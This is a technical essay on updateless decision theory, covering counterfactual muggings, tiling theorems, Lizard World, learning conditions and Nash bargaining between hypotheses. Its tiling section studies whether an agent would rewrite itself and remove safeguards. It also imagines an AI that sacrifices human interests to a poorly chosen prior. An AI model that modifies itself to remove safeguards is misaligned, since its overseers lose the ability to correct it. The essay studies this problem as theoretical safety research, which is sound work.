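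A further limit holds either way. UDT gives an optimal procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them. Compare the ordinary mugging with one in which the coin had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. Suppose the subjective state records how the coin landed and what each action will now bring in, and nothing else. After tails, the agent is at the same decision-point in both games, since it is certain of tails and knows that paying will cost $100. A decision procedure must therefore give the same answer in both. But a policy of paying is worth $4,950 in the ordinary game and

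0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100 = −$89.90

in the other. Whichever way the procedure answers, it does badly in one of them.

The decision-point doesn't include the prior, so a UDT agent must supply its own. Causal and evidential decision theory need only the decision-point. They are optimal for fewer problems, but a designer can write down either one as a single procedure without knowing which problem the agent will face. The difference matters little if the agent has a prior anyway, as does AIXI, an idealised agent that starts with a prior over all computable environments. Demski suggests including the prior in the subjective state, alongside the revised probabilities. In the example, the two decision-points would then differ and the agent could answer each correctly.

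With this repair, the agent does well if the prior in its subjective state matches the problem, but nothing guarantees that it will. Demski illustrates this difficulty with Lizard World, where an agent keeps acting on a poor prior long after experience has contradicted it. He expects the harm to be greatest where an agent's concepts change, so that its later beliefs concern events the earlier prior didn't contain.

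### One question or two

Some philosophers think the theories don't really conflict, because an updateful theory evaluates actions and UDT evaluates policies, so both can be correct. Will MacAskill defends a view of this kind in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. His "global" version of causal decision theory applies the same standard separately to acts, characters and other things. On this version, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski attributes a similar view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann on the basis of conversations. Cole Wyeth, another researcher in the area, goes further and treats the theories of actions, policies and agents as separate fields.

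MacAskill's Bomb problem shows why this reading is appealing. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases has placed a bomb in the left of two transparent boxes if and only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing a bomb there, would take the right one. Taking the right box has a small but certain cost. Even though the agent now sees a bomb in the left box, a policy of taking that box has the higher expected utility under the prior, unless death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as the small cost, because agents with that policy almost never see a bomb. Requiring the agent to have accurate beliefs does not rule the case out, since the predictor sometimes errs and an agent with this policy will occasionally find a bomb in the left box. On the two-question reading, one can admire the policy and still say that taking the left box at that moment would be a terrible mistake.

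Demski rejects this reconciliation. He argues that if a decision problem takes a procedure as its input, we can run the candidate procedures and compare their average utility, so the answer no longer depends on which question we ask. This reply assumes too much of what MacAskill disputes. A test that takes procedures as inputs will rank procedures, and MacAskill can accept the whole ranking and still want to know what someone looking at a bomb should do.

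His other reply is that an agent observed in nature makes many decisions that serve shared purposes, much as the parts of an animal work together to keep it alive. Advice that sets an agent's decisions against one another therefore fails as advice to that agent. One way to make this precise is to require Pareto optimality, which means that no other procedure is better by the standards of some decision-points without being worse by the standards of others.

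The symmetric mugging described earlier, in which Omega asks for $100 on either side of the coin and rewards anyone who would also have paid on the other, is a good test. Let t and h be 1 if the agent pays after tails and after heads, and 0 if it refuses. By the lights of each decision-point, the procedure is worth

after tails: 10,000h − 100t;

after heads: 10,000t − 100h.

An updating agent that treats the two responses as independent refuses both times and gets nothing. Paying both times would be a gain of $9,900 when evaluated from each decision-point. Refusing therefore fails the requirement by the agent's own standards.

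In the original mugging, Omega asks only after tails, so there is a single decision-point, and refusing is best as judged from that point. The requirement therefore permits refusal. Demski allows for this in a sketch based on Geometric UDT, his proposal for bargaining among an agent's hypotheses. In the sketch, the agent can be uncertain about which worlds it cares about. If it counts the coin's result among these uncertainties, it may decline to pay for the sake of a world it no longer believes in. If it treats every fact this way, it behaves like a fully updateful agent, and if it treats none this way, it follows ordinary UDT. Demski says the picture isn't fully worked out. As it stands, it supports updateless choice wherever an agent's decisions would otherwise defeat each other, which is a much weaker position than classic UDT.

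### Agents that have no wish to change themselves

If the binding argument is right, it should be possible to prove mathematically that a UDT agent, unlike an updating agent, would not choose to rewrite itself. Researchers call this tiling. An agent's properties tile if the agent would not remove them when given the chance to modify its later decisions. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski invited others to join a research project to develop decision theories in the spirit of UDT and prove that they tile. Part of the motive is AI safety, because a safeguard is of little use if the system would choose to remove it.

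Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff earlier studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, made it very hard for these agents to trust successors that reasoned as they did. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this point with agents that maximise expected utility, in what they describe as mathematical sketches.

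In their model, taking a self-modifying action forces particular responses to other observations. Each self-modifying action a has a sham version â that looks identical from outside but does not modify the agent. If a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron, the sham is to make the same motions without altering the circuit. Any policy π can be rewritten by replacing each self-modifying action with its sham and writing the forced responses directly into the policy. Repeating this until no self-modification remains gives the effective policy, eff(π), which behaves outwardly just as π does. They assume that this process always ends and gives a single result.

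The result for UDT1.1 needs one further assumption, Policy Fairness, under which two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Given this assumption, any self-modifying policy π has the same expected utility as eff(π), which contains no self-modification. So UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying because UDT1.1 selects all its responses in one calculation, so it has no later decision to trust. They want a result that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor on general grounds without first working out everything the successor will do.

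Dai's original UDT1 suits this purpose better because it is uncertain about its other responses, but it has the coordination problem described earlier. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice. Its memory of the first press is erased before the second, but it knows which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to its other press being red, then its expected payoff is $5r for pressing red and $10(1 − r) for pressing green. Red looks better whenever r exceeds 2/3, so an agent with that belief can end up pressing red both times. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself, so any tiling theorem for UDT1 must exclude these cases.

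An early version of the theorem excludes them wholesale. It assumes that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's actual one, each of its actions also looks at least as good when considered separately. Tiling follows, but the authors concede that the agent then trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" about the quality of its decisions. Their main theorem replaces this with five conditions:

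- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action forces one response, to a different observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: the expected utility of a self-modifying action equals that of its sham, given that the policy already contains the forced response.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that each of its actions will be the output of the UDT1 rule, without having to know which action that is.
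- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that its best later response, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair of responses.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: given only that its later response will be the one from the best pair, whatever that is, the agent expects at least as much as it would if it knew the response by name.

Now suppose the agent considers a self-modifying action. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that this action is worth as much as its sham combined with the forced response. That is at most the value of the best pair of a present action without self-modification and a later response. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the agent can expect at least the value of the best pair if it chooses the best present action and knows only that its later response will come from that pair. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure imply that the agent knows this even without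 self-modification. The agent therefore gains nothing by modifying itself instead of taking the best ordinary action.

This proof comes closer to real self-trust, because the agent relies on its later self's way of deciding without predicting its actions. But Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption, which the authors compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires probabilities about the agent's own expectations, which are hard to define without paradox. Limited Self-Modification excludes the permanent changes that would worry a designer most. The authors suspect that realistic theorems will still need some such limit, since a learning agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

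*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the most demanding condition. If the agent's estimate of its future best response falls short by at most ε, the same proof shows that self-modification can look better by at most ε, because the proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once. This part is easy to check. The paper also argues that, for a certain kind of learning agent, the average shortfall over many rounds tends to zero. That claim needs more assumptions, including that the agent's responses to different observations are statistically independent or that a substitute condition holds. Even if the average tends to zero, there can be occasional large errors, and one may be enough if it leads to a change the agent can't undo.

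According to Demski's *understanding trust project update*, he drafted *Understanding Trust* in 2024, and Hsia and Rapoport joined as co-authors through a project with four mentees in spring 2025. His stated interests now extend beyond updateless agents. According to *Abram Demski*, his profile for the research mentoring programme MATS, he wants to model when one updating reasoner should trust another, using logical inductors to represent both.

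None of the theorems requires a good prior. The agent evaluates self-modification with the same probabilities it uses for everything else, so an agent with an absurd prior that meets the conditions will also have no incentive to change it. Tiling shows that UDT can be stable, an advantage over causal decision theory, but a stable agent may still be consistently wrong.

### When a later choice correlates with more than an earlier one

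In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that an agent may prefer a successor that is not updateless. (EDT is evidential decision theory.) In the example, Alice and Bob each launch a program, and the programs play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Each person can launch either a program that always defects or an updateless one, which compares the expected utility of its possible actions under its owner's prior. If both launch updateless programs, the two are so similar that they will almost certainly act alike. Neither side can observe or predict what the other has launched.

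Alice follows evidential decision theory. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob will launch the updateless program, and she regards her own choice of program as no evidence about what he or his program will do. Her prior gives three relevant values:

- If her updateless program cooperates, she expects −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4.
- If her updateless program defects, she expects about $0, because Bob's program would then defect too.
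- If she launches the program that always defects, she expects 0.5 × 10 = $5.

The updateless program would cooperate, since 4 is more than 0. But Alice launches the defector, since 5 is more than 4. If Bob reasons the same way, both earn nothing, although a pair of updateless programs would have earned $9 each. Alice and her program disagree because the program's choice correlates with what Bob's program does, while her own earlier choice does not. All three values come from the same prior, so updating does not cause the disagreement.

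The example undermines a common form of the binding argument, according to which any agent free to rewrite itself would adopt UDT. Finnveden's evidential agent wants a successor that acts on the correlations the agent has at the time of the rewrite and ignores any the successor acquires later. Such a successor would help only those the original agent had reason to help. Finnveden expects this to hold generally but doesn't prove it.

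The fairness conditions in the tiling theorems rule this case out. If "launch the defector" is treated as a self-modifying action that forces the response "defect", and Alice's later self would otherwise act as the updateless program does, Fine-Grained Fairness requires the launch to be worth as much as leaving the later self alone and learning that it defects. Under Alice's prior, the launch is worth $5 and the alternative is worth $0, because a defection that the later self chooses is evidence that Bob's program also defects, while a forced defection is not. Policy Fairness fails for the same reason if Alice's prior treats whole policies this way.

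Demski and his co-authors argue that every tiling theorem needs some fairness assumption, because an environment could otherwise punish agents that tile. They motivate the assumption by saying that a fair problem doesn't penalise agents for how they think. But nobody in Finnveden's example penalises agents for how they think. The payoffs depend only on who sends money to whom, and Alice's way of thinking matters only because it resembles that of Bob's program. The formal condition therefore excludes more problems than its informal justification supports.

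*Understanding Trust* doesn't discuss Finnveden's example, so how realistic fairness is has to be argued from the two sets of assumptions. Finnveden's assumptions are also strong. He supposes that agents learn nothing about each other that depends on the choice at issue, and he acknowledges that launching the updateless program would be much better if both sides could see what the other had launched. The problems that originally motivated UDT all contain a predictor who responds to the agent's policy. In those settings, an agent that secretly plans to replace itself with a defector would often be found out, so fairness is a reasonable approximation. It looks much less safe among agents that are distant or can't see each other.

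How correlated the earlier choices are also matters. Let d be the amount by which Alice's launching the updateless program raises the probability that Bob launches his. Launching it then earns her 10d − 1 dollars more than launching the defector, so she prefers it once d exceeds 0.1. If Bob tosses a coin to decide, d is zero, but if he is an evidential agent in exactly Alice's position, it is hard to see why it would be, since similar people choosing for similar reasons tend to choose alike. Fairness is therefore most nearly true when an agent's earlier decisions are about as closely tied to other people's as its later ones will be, and there is no general reason to expect this when the agent's way of reasoning changes over time.

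Finnveden's successor agents also don't follow a fixed estimate of these correlations. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a nearly free test shows whether the correlation between their choices is 0.5 or 0.1, which are equally likely. Paying is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 in the first case and 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −$0.70 in the second. Always paying is worth −$0.10 on average, while testing and paying only when the correlation is high is worth $0.25 minus the cost of the test. Both should therefore want to run the test and have their successors act on its result.

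Such learning needn't erode cooperation over time. Let x and y be two things Alice might do, let x′ be Bob's counterpart to x, and define her influence on him as

d = p(x′ | x) − p(x′ | y).

If a piece of evidence e is equally likely whichever she does, then averaging over its possible values gives

Σ p(e) · [p(x′ | x, e) − p(x′ | y, e)] = d.

The evidence can raise or lower her estimate in a particular case, but it leaves the average unchanged. But once she knows Bob's choice itself, both conditional probabilities are 1 or both are 0, and the influence disappears. A successor that wants to preserve its parent's reasons for cooperating can therefore learn a great deal about how the parties' choices were connected, so long as it doesn't use the choices themselves to estimate the connection.

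## The view that an updateless agent must eventually learn

The case for a fixed prior assumes that the agent has a suitable one. Demski points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that the usual thought experiment begins with Omega announcing tails, and that the reader has to reconstruct a prior in which heads was equally likely. He considers this reconstruction important enough to study in its own right. Nobody does it for an agent in the real world.

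According to Demski, a realistic account of how an agent comes to face a counterfactual mugging needs three assumptions: the agent has existed for some time and learned a fair amount, it has enough evidence to be confident that it now faces this problem, and nothing else in its prior would sway UDT's decision. An updateful agent does not need the third assumption. Demski finds that assumption implausible because an agent must start with a broad prior to learn what sort of world it is in, and broad priors contain many strange worlds. The Solomonoff prior, for instance, gives some weight to every computable world and more to those with shorter descriptions.

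The LessWrong reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, says that UDT works well in well-defined problems to which the prior gives a high probability, but "in some senses, does not learn".

### Lizard World

In Demski's example, an agent's prior gives a 50 per cent chance that it lives in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy agrees with an updateful theory, ignoring only how the agent responds to their own offer. The exception is necessary because the offer is itself a kind of counterfactual mugging.

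Let w be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward there in dollars, and suppose that Omega runs a single mugging on Earth at the usual stakes. The two policies are worth

pay on Earth: (1 − w) × 4,950;

refuse on Earth: w × R.

UDT therefore refuses whenever wR exceeds (1 − w) × 4,950. At w = 0.5, any reward above $4,950 is enough. At w = 0.001 the lizards must offer about $4.95 million, and at one in a million about $4.95 billion.

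Even if the agent has spent decades on Earth and has no doubt about where it is, neither line changes, because UDT still uses w. Planning a different response to each observation doesn't help, because what the agent does on Earth affects what it would have received in Lizard World.

The same calculation applies to choices unrelated to muggings. Suppose that in a Lizard World, lizards reward people who never wear hats on Earth, and that a hat is worth $1 to the agent. If the Lizard World has a prior probability of one in a million, a reward of about $1 million is enough to determine the agent's choice. Bounding utility helps with large decisions, because the reward in an improbable world can't keep growing to offset its low probability, but it helps less with small decisions.

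One commenter replied that the prior will also contain opposite lizards, who punish whatever the first kind reward, so there is a systematic effect only if one kind outweighs the other. Suppose the first kind have a weight of 0.001 and the second 0.0009, with $10 million at stake for each. The weighted stakes are then $10,000 and $9,000, and the difference of $1,000 is too small to stop the agent paying Omega. If the second kind have a weight of only 0.0004, the difference is $6,000 and the agent refuses. Demski accepted that he had overstated his case, but didn't expect everything to cancel. He now says that in many situations, a broad prior not designed with this problem in mind will probably let other possibilities outweigh what the agent knows about its own branch. This weaker claim seems right, because for the lizards to cancel in the hat example, their weighted stakes would have to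 match to within about $1 in $10,000, and something similar would have to hold for every small decision the agent makes.

Another commenter asked why this is a problem for UDT in particular. An ordinary Bayesian might think it likely that a God who never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so go without apples all its life. Demski calls this the heaven-and-hell problem and agrees that it is real. He thinks UDT has it too, with the lizards on top, and that an updateful agent has three remedies:

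- Evidence can count against the hypothesis. If each day's observations are ten times as likely on Earth as in Lizard World, six days reduce even odds to one in a million. UDT continues to use even odds.
- A simplicity prior can penalise the hypothesis for being complicated. This does less against the lizards, who might reward conduct in many worlds, so that a description of them need not single out Earth.
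- People can correct the agent's estimates of how valuable its options are. Such feedback doesn't change the prior weight of Lizard World, which is the number UDT uses.

The two theories differ most on the first remedy, but it does not help with the commenter's example. No observation made before death counts against a God who never intervenes, so an updating agent must also rely on its prior there. Most strange hypotheses, however, eventually conflict with experience. An updating agent can then discard them, but UDT cannot if they reward conduct elsewhere.

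A third suggestion was to ignore the lizards to save computing power. The argument is that a world with resources like ours probably wouldn't simulate us, and a much richer world would have little reason to influence people too limited to analyse it. That may deal with lizards who are bargaining for something, but Demski's lizards don't need us to understand them, because they simply like updateful behaviour.

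### Two conditions on learning

Demski formalises the complaint as two conditions. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be P₀ updated on everything the agent has actually observed by time n.

**Learning-UDT.** For every n there is a time tₙ such that every decision the agent makes after tₙ maximises expected utility under Pₙ.

**Eventual Learning.** There is a function f, which never decreases and grows without bound, such that at every time t the agent does what UDT recommends with P_f(t) as its prior.

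Learning-UDT is more demanding than Eventual Learning, which lets the agent abandon P₀. One commenter wondered why an agent couldn't follow P₀ for a while and then switch to another prior. Demski answered that the Learning-UDT condition covers all decisions after tₙ. Since n can be 0, the agent must at some point start acting as classic UDT does with its original prior, and keep doing so. The same holds for P₁, P₂ and every later prior, which is possible only if their recommendations eventually coincide.

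Any agent that satisfies Learning-UDT also satisfies Eventual Learning after an initial period. To see this, let f(t) be the largest n ≤ t for which the times t₀ to tₙ have all passed. Demski states that Eventual Learning and classic UDT together imply Learning-UDT, but this needs a further condition, because an agent can agree with its first and latest priors while disagreeing with one in between.

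Suppose worlds A, B and C are equally likely. The agent is in C, where its first observation rules out A and its second rules out B. Every week after that, it can accept an offer of $1. For each offer the agent would accept in C, a predictor gives it $10 in A and takes $5 from it in B. Accepting is therefore worth $2 on average under P₀, −$2 under P₁ and $1 under P₂. An agent that always accepts obeys classic UDT, and it satisfies Eventual Learning by acting on P₂ and the priors after it. But it acts against P₁ every week, forever. The implication holds if the intermediate priors come to agree as well, which is probably what Demski intended.

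Eventual Learning sets no minimum delay. An agent that uses P_t at time t has f(t) = t, so it satisfies the condition trivially, although it is completely updateful and refuses every mugging. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* says in a footnote that this agent also counts as Learning-UDT. That is true if the agent only has to act on each Pₙ at some time, since it acts on Pₙ at time n, but not under the stricter wording above. In the single-coin repetition, for example, the agent never pays after tails, whereas P₀ recommends paying every week.

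Demski says he really wants a slower rate of learning, so that an agent facing a fresh coin each week eventually learns to pay. A short delay can achieve this. Suppose f(t) = t − 1, where each time step is a week. When Omega asks for money in week t, the agent uses everything it had learned by the week before, including Omega's record, but not the latest toss, so it values paying at $4,950.

A fixed delay fails if Omega tosses the coin early enough. If the toss comes two weeks before the request, the agent has already updated on the result and refuses to pay. The delay could instead grow with the agent's age. If f(t) is half of t, rounded down, the agent doesn't update on a toss in week 1,000 until week 2,000. But f must eventually pass every observation, so in the single-coin repetition the agent always stops paying at some point. The condition puts no limit on how long this takes, so two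 agents that both satisfy it can stop decades apart.

### What learning costs

Take the single-coin repetition with a weekly discount factor of 0.99, where always paying is worth $495,000 under the prior. An agent that stops after 100 weeks gives up

4,950 × (0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.99¹⁰¹ + …) = 495,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰,

or about $181,000. If the coin did land tails, stopping saves the agent about $3,700 in discounted payments. The rest of the calculation concerns the heads world, where stopping would have cost it about $366,000.

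Waiting longer makes this cost as small as one likes, but it also prolongs the harm that a bad prior does. Suppose the agent is on Earth, Omega offers a mugging on a fresh coin every week, and the lizards' reward is large enough to make the agent refuse until it takes in where it is. The same delay then has opposite effects in the two problems:

| Delay before an observation counts | Loss in the single-coin repetition, measured by the prior | Loss to the lizards, measured on Earth |
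|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | $448,000 | $47,000 |
| 100 weeks | $181,000 | $314,000 |
| 500 weeks | $3,000 | $492,000 |

The standard of evaluation differs between the columns. Under P₀, an agent makes a mistake when it gives up the lizards' reward, just as it does when it stops paying Omega. Anyone who accepts P₀ as the final standard will therefore see Eventual Learning as a drawback in both problems.

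In a dialogue at the end of Demski's essay, an imagined Bayesian objects that UDT departs from the best play on Earth only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning tells the agent to ignore that reason. Demski replies that a reason found in the prior need not be a good one. When philosophers set up a decision problem, they stipulate that the prior describes the situation well. Updateless choice has an advantage under that assumption, but nothing comparable supports Lizard World.

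The Bayesian also uses the binding argument, which says that before the toss, the agent that would stop after 100 weeks should be willing to spend up to $181,000 on a device that keeps it paying. Eventual Learning thus fails the test that a theory should not advise its own replacement. In 2024 Demski answered that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT either, and that an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance. Demski and colleagues have since sketched such theorems, which weakens the first half of this answer. The second half was never very strong. Demski says that if a person can see that UDT has a learning problem, so can a rational agent, but an agent that evaluates everything by P₀ doesn't see a problem, because it expects the lizards to pay.

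A better way to choose the delay might be to look at what each decision affects. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, considers an agent that must learn which decision tree it is in. Versions of the agent that have observed different things may then disagree about what their actions do elsewhere, and work against each other. Diffractor's proposal is to use different beliefs for different effects of the same action:

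- For effects on the future, the agent uses its present beliefs.
- For effects on its own past, it uses the beliefs of the past self who expected to be affected.
- For effects on other branches, it uses the latest beliefs it held before it knew which branch it would be in.

With a fresh coin every week, the last rule selects the moment just before the current toss. By then the agent has learned all it can about Omega, so it pays for the right reason. The rule uses no fixed delay, and Omega gains nothing by tossing the coin early.

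The argument for using such late beliefs is that an agent can usually choose better when it knows more. If it waits, it can expect to get the average, over what it might learn, of the value its best option will then appear to have. This is at least as high as the best average value it can get by choosing now. The argument assumes that deciding on an action now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that action. Diffractor calls this assumption the most dubious step. It fails if an opponent can see commitments made today but can't predict the later choice, or if the later estimates will be predictably wrong. The proposal includes a correction for such cases.

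However, these rules don't amount to Eventual Learning. In the single-coin repetition, the last beliefs the agent held before the toss never change, so it keeps paying. In Lizard World, the relevant beliefs may date from the beginning of the agent's life. Diffractor allows present stakes to override an old promise if they are much larger than the past self foresaw. Otherwise, the proposal relies on such cross-branch effects being rare, or on limits to how much they can require of the agent.

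### Limiting entanglement in the prior

An agent could also keep classic UDT and use a prior that contains only a limited amount of cross-branch entanglement. Demski compares this with the no-traps assumption in learning theory. A trap is an action, such as eating a poisonous mushroom, whose harm no later learning can undo. If any untried action might be fatal, exploring may be irrational, so theorists studying how agents learn often assume there are no traps, though nobody thinks this is true of the real world. Entanglement that never ends similarly blocks learning in UDT, so Demski suggests studying UDT under an assumption that excludes it.

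Demski's imagined opponent answers that anyone who limits entanglement in the prior must explain why reality limits it too, or they are advising people to be deluded. Demski concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that reality permits both Lizard World and the single-coin repetition. The objection is stronger against an agent's belief than against a theorem's assumption. A theorist can prove results about worlds without traps and leave the other worlds for later, but an agent that believes there are no traps will eat the mushroom, and one that believes no entanglement lasts will refuse a long series of muggings worth accepting.

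Diffractor, whom Demski credits with some progress on the problem, has worked out one version of the assumption. Suppose that changing the agent's action in one situation changes the probability of a given event by the same amount, whatever the agent does elsewhere. These changes then add up, and their total is limited because no probability can exceed 1. If each of 100 decisions could raise the probability of an event by 3 percentage points, some policy would raise it by 300 points, which is impossible, so at most 33 decisions can have that much influence.

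Under this assumption, a single lizard reward of $10 million at w = 0.001 can induce at most two refusals, after which the agent pays Omega. Refusing one of Omega's muggings costs the agent about $4,945 under the prior, so a refusal is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the reward by at least 49 percentage points. The assumption excludes lizards who reward only a perfect record of refusals, because the effect of one refusal then depends on all the others.

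However, the limit applies to each event separately, and a world can contain any number of events. Lizards who pay a new $5 million reward each week for that week's refusal stay within the limit and can go on buying refusals forever. Omega also stays within the limit in the single-coin repetition, because each $10,000 payment after heads depends on only one decision after tails. A prior can therefore meet Diffractor's assumption and still make UDT pay every week. To guarantee Eventual Learning, one would have to limit the total sacrifices that the agent could ever have to make for the sake of a branch.

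Demski suspects that limited computing power might impose such a limit automatically. Entanglement depends on what the agent believes about correlations between branches, and a bounded agent can hold only finitely many such beliefs at once. This doesn't seem sufficient either, since entanglement in the single-coin repetition requires only one new belief a week.

Some narrow priors satisfy Learning-UDT. If the agent is certain that it will face an honest Omega with a fresh coin each week, then paying in every round is optimal under P₀, and paying in every round after n is optimal under Pₙ, since those coins are still untossed. The agent pays, so its policy is eventually optimal under all its priors. With the single coin, no policy can satisfy the condition, because after tails, paying every week is optimal under P₀ but never paying is optimal under P₁. Lizard World leads to the same conflict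 if the lizards offer enough.

Demski poses as an open problem whether a rich prior can, like the narrow one, let the agent learn which of many problems it faces, including counterfactual muggings, and still satisfy Learning-UDT. Demski says it is unclear whether anyone can construct such a prior, and nobody is known to have done so. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, expects her own regret condition to imply something like Eventual Learning, but hasn't yet proved it.

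### Uncertainty about which prior is correct

Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn, but he doesn't endorse it as a norm of rationality. His own explanation of when an agent should update starts with where its prior comes from.

The imagined Bayesian says that an agent has no choice but to trust its prior, which is its best description of reality. For support, the Bayesian cites Ben Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*. If an agent rates sets of beliefs by how useful it expects them to be in later decisions, its own beliefs tend to come out on top. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice can consistently think that Bob's probabilities are better than hers, perhaps because he has more information, so long as she doesn't know exactly what they are. If Q stands for Bob's probabilities,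 her trust takes the form

P(A | Q(A) = q) = q.

So if she learns that Bob gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, she adopts that figure herself.

The Bayesian accepts this but says Alice then needs no separate procedure for changing her priors, because she can treat Bob's probabilities as another observation and have a policy ready for each possible answer. Demski first replies that to plan for every set of beliefs Bob or her later self might have, Alice must represent all of them within her own, and they may be at least as complex as hers. He doesn't want to rest his case on this objection, because it would leave UDT as the ideal that limited agents approximate.

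His main argument is a thought experiment about building an AI. Suppose we know the correct human utility function, can build a working UDT machine, and only have to choose its prior. A very broad prior would make the machine sacrifice our interests for the sake of worlds we don't believe in. A prior with too much knowledge built in would make it refuse trades we would endorse. The Bayesian therefore recommends giving it exactly our own prior. But we don't know our prior in detail, so the machine would have to learn it.

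Suppose that only two candidates remain, and that we can't tell which is right but the machine will be able to. If it is also updateless about which is right, it will evaluate its policies with a fixed mixture of the two. One candidate might be so bad that giving it even half the weight leads to catastrophe, as judged by the other. The Bayesian agrees that we would then want the machine to update on which candidate is right, while remaining updateless about ordinary matters such as Omega's coin.

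Demski says people are in the machine's position, because we are still working out which prior to use. He speaks of the "correct" prior because he thinks we are uncertain about which beliefs we should endorse, not just which ones we have. *Geometric UDT* extends the idea to values. If the correct values differ from world to world, uncertainty about what one ought to value becomes uncertainty about the correct prior.

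A commenter doubted that the thought experiment called for any updating of this kind. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. An ordinary UDT machine can handle this by starting with the prior that the $100 is in whichever envelope the computation names. If it has time, it runs the computation and opens that envelope. Otherwise it opens neither, since opening one at random loses $4,950 on average.

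Demski replied that each possibility in this example concerns only its own world. The problem arises when a hypothesis's utility depends on what the agent does in worlds where that hypothesis is false, as in Lizard World. The commenter wasn't sure that such hypotheses made sense. Demski answered that some do, but that his argument doesn't depend on it, since a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning. The thought experiment therefore supports updating on the correct prior only where the candidates depend on each other's worlds in this way. It also leaves open how to distinguish evidence about the correct prior from evidence about the world, and another commenter argued that no such distinction can make an update safe in general.

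The critic who raised the heaven-and-hell problem thought the difficulty had more to do with philosophy than with learning, because working out what our priors should be is a philosophical task and a reasonable prior would give strange gods little weight from the start. Demski agreed that the two subjects are very close. The difference matters mainly because of timing. Classic UDT could use a good prior if philosophers settled on one before the agent had to act. But if the work continues while the agent is making decisions, the agent must either keep a prior it no longer endorses or replace it, in which case it is no longer following UDT with P₀.

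## Bargaining between hypotheses

An agent that is unsure of its prior can divide it into hypotheses instead of keeping or replacing it. The agent then treats each hypothesis as a party with its own interests and follows a policy that all the parties could accept. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* credits this suggestion to Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor. The agent does the bargaining as a calculation. It works out what each policy is worth if a given hypothesis is true, then applies a rule for fair division to those numbers.

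### The Nash bargaining solution

The best-known rule of this kind comes from economics. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating, but in several different ways. Each possible agreement gives them a pair of utilities (v₁, v₂). If they fail to agree they get (d₁, d₂), the disagreement point. The lecture notes *Bargaining* list four conditions that a fair rule should meet:

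- The rule never picks an agreement if another would be better for one person and no worse for the other.
- If the two positions are interchangeable, both people get the same.
- Measuring either person's utility on a different scale makes no difference.
- Taking away agreements that the rule would not have chosen makes no difference.

Only one rule meets all four. Among the agreements with v₁ ≥ d₁ and v₂ ≥ d₂, it picks the one that maximises

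(v₁ − d₁) · (v₂ − d₂).

The proof assumes that the two people can also agree to a lottery between any two agreements, which ensures that there is a single best pair of utilities.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods without money. The rule leaves Bill 12 units of utility better off and Jack 5, for a product of 60. Bill has to hand over a ball that he values at 2 and Jack values at 1. If he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum but a smaller product, 56. A unit of utility adds more to the product when it goes to whoever has gained less so far.

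Two people who can't agree can walk away, and the lecture notes define a game's disagreement point as what each player could guarantee alone. Hypotheses held by one agent have no such fallback, because the agent will follow some policy in any case. Its designer has to stipulate what counts as disagreement, and the outcome of the bargaining depends heavily on that choice.

### Five offers and $500

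Demski's first attempt appears in a footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. An agent starts with $500, and Omega makes it five offers on the result of a single coin flip. An agent whose policy is to accept k offers ends with 500 + 10,000k dollars after heads and 500 − 100k after tails. Demski treats heads and tails as the two parties and sets the disagreement point at $0 for both, so the rule maximises the product of the agent's final wealth after heads and its final wealth after tails.

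| Offers accepted | Final wealth after heads | Final wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Under the product rule, the agent pays twice and then refuses. Each payment is harder to justify than the last because it takes a larger share of what remains after tails. Classic UDT would pay all five times, since expected wealth after k payments is 500 + 4,950k, and would have nothing left after tails. If the agent can draw lots in advance and Omega responds to the draw, it does best under the product rule to pay twice for certain and a third time with a probability of 47.5 per cent. It gives up 49.5 per cent of its starting wealth if there are enough offers, so an agent with $5,000 would accept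 all five.

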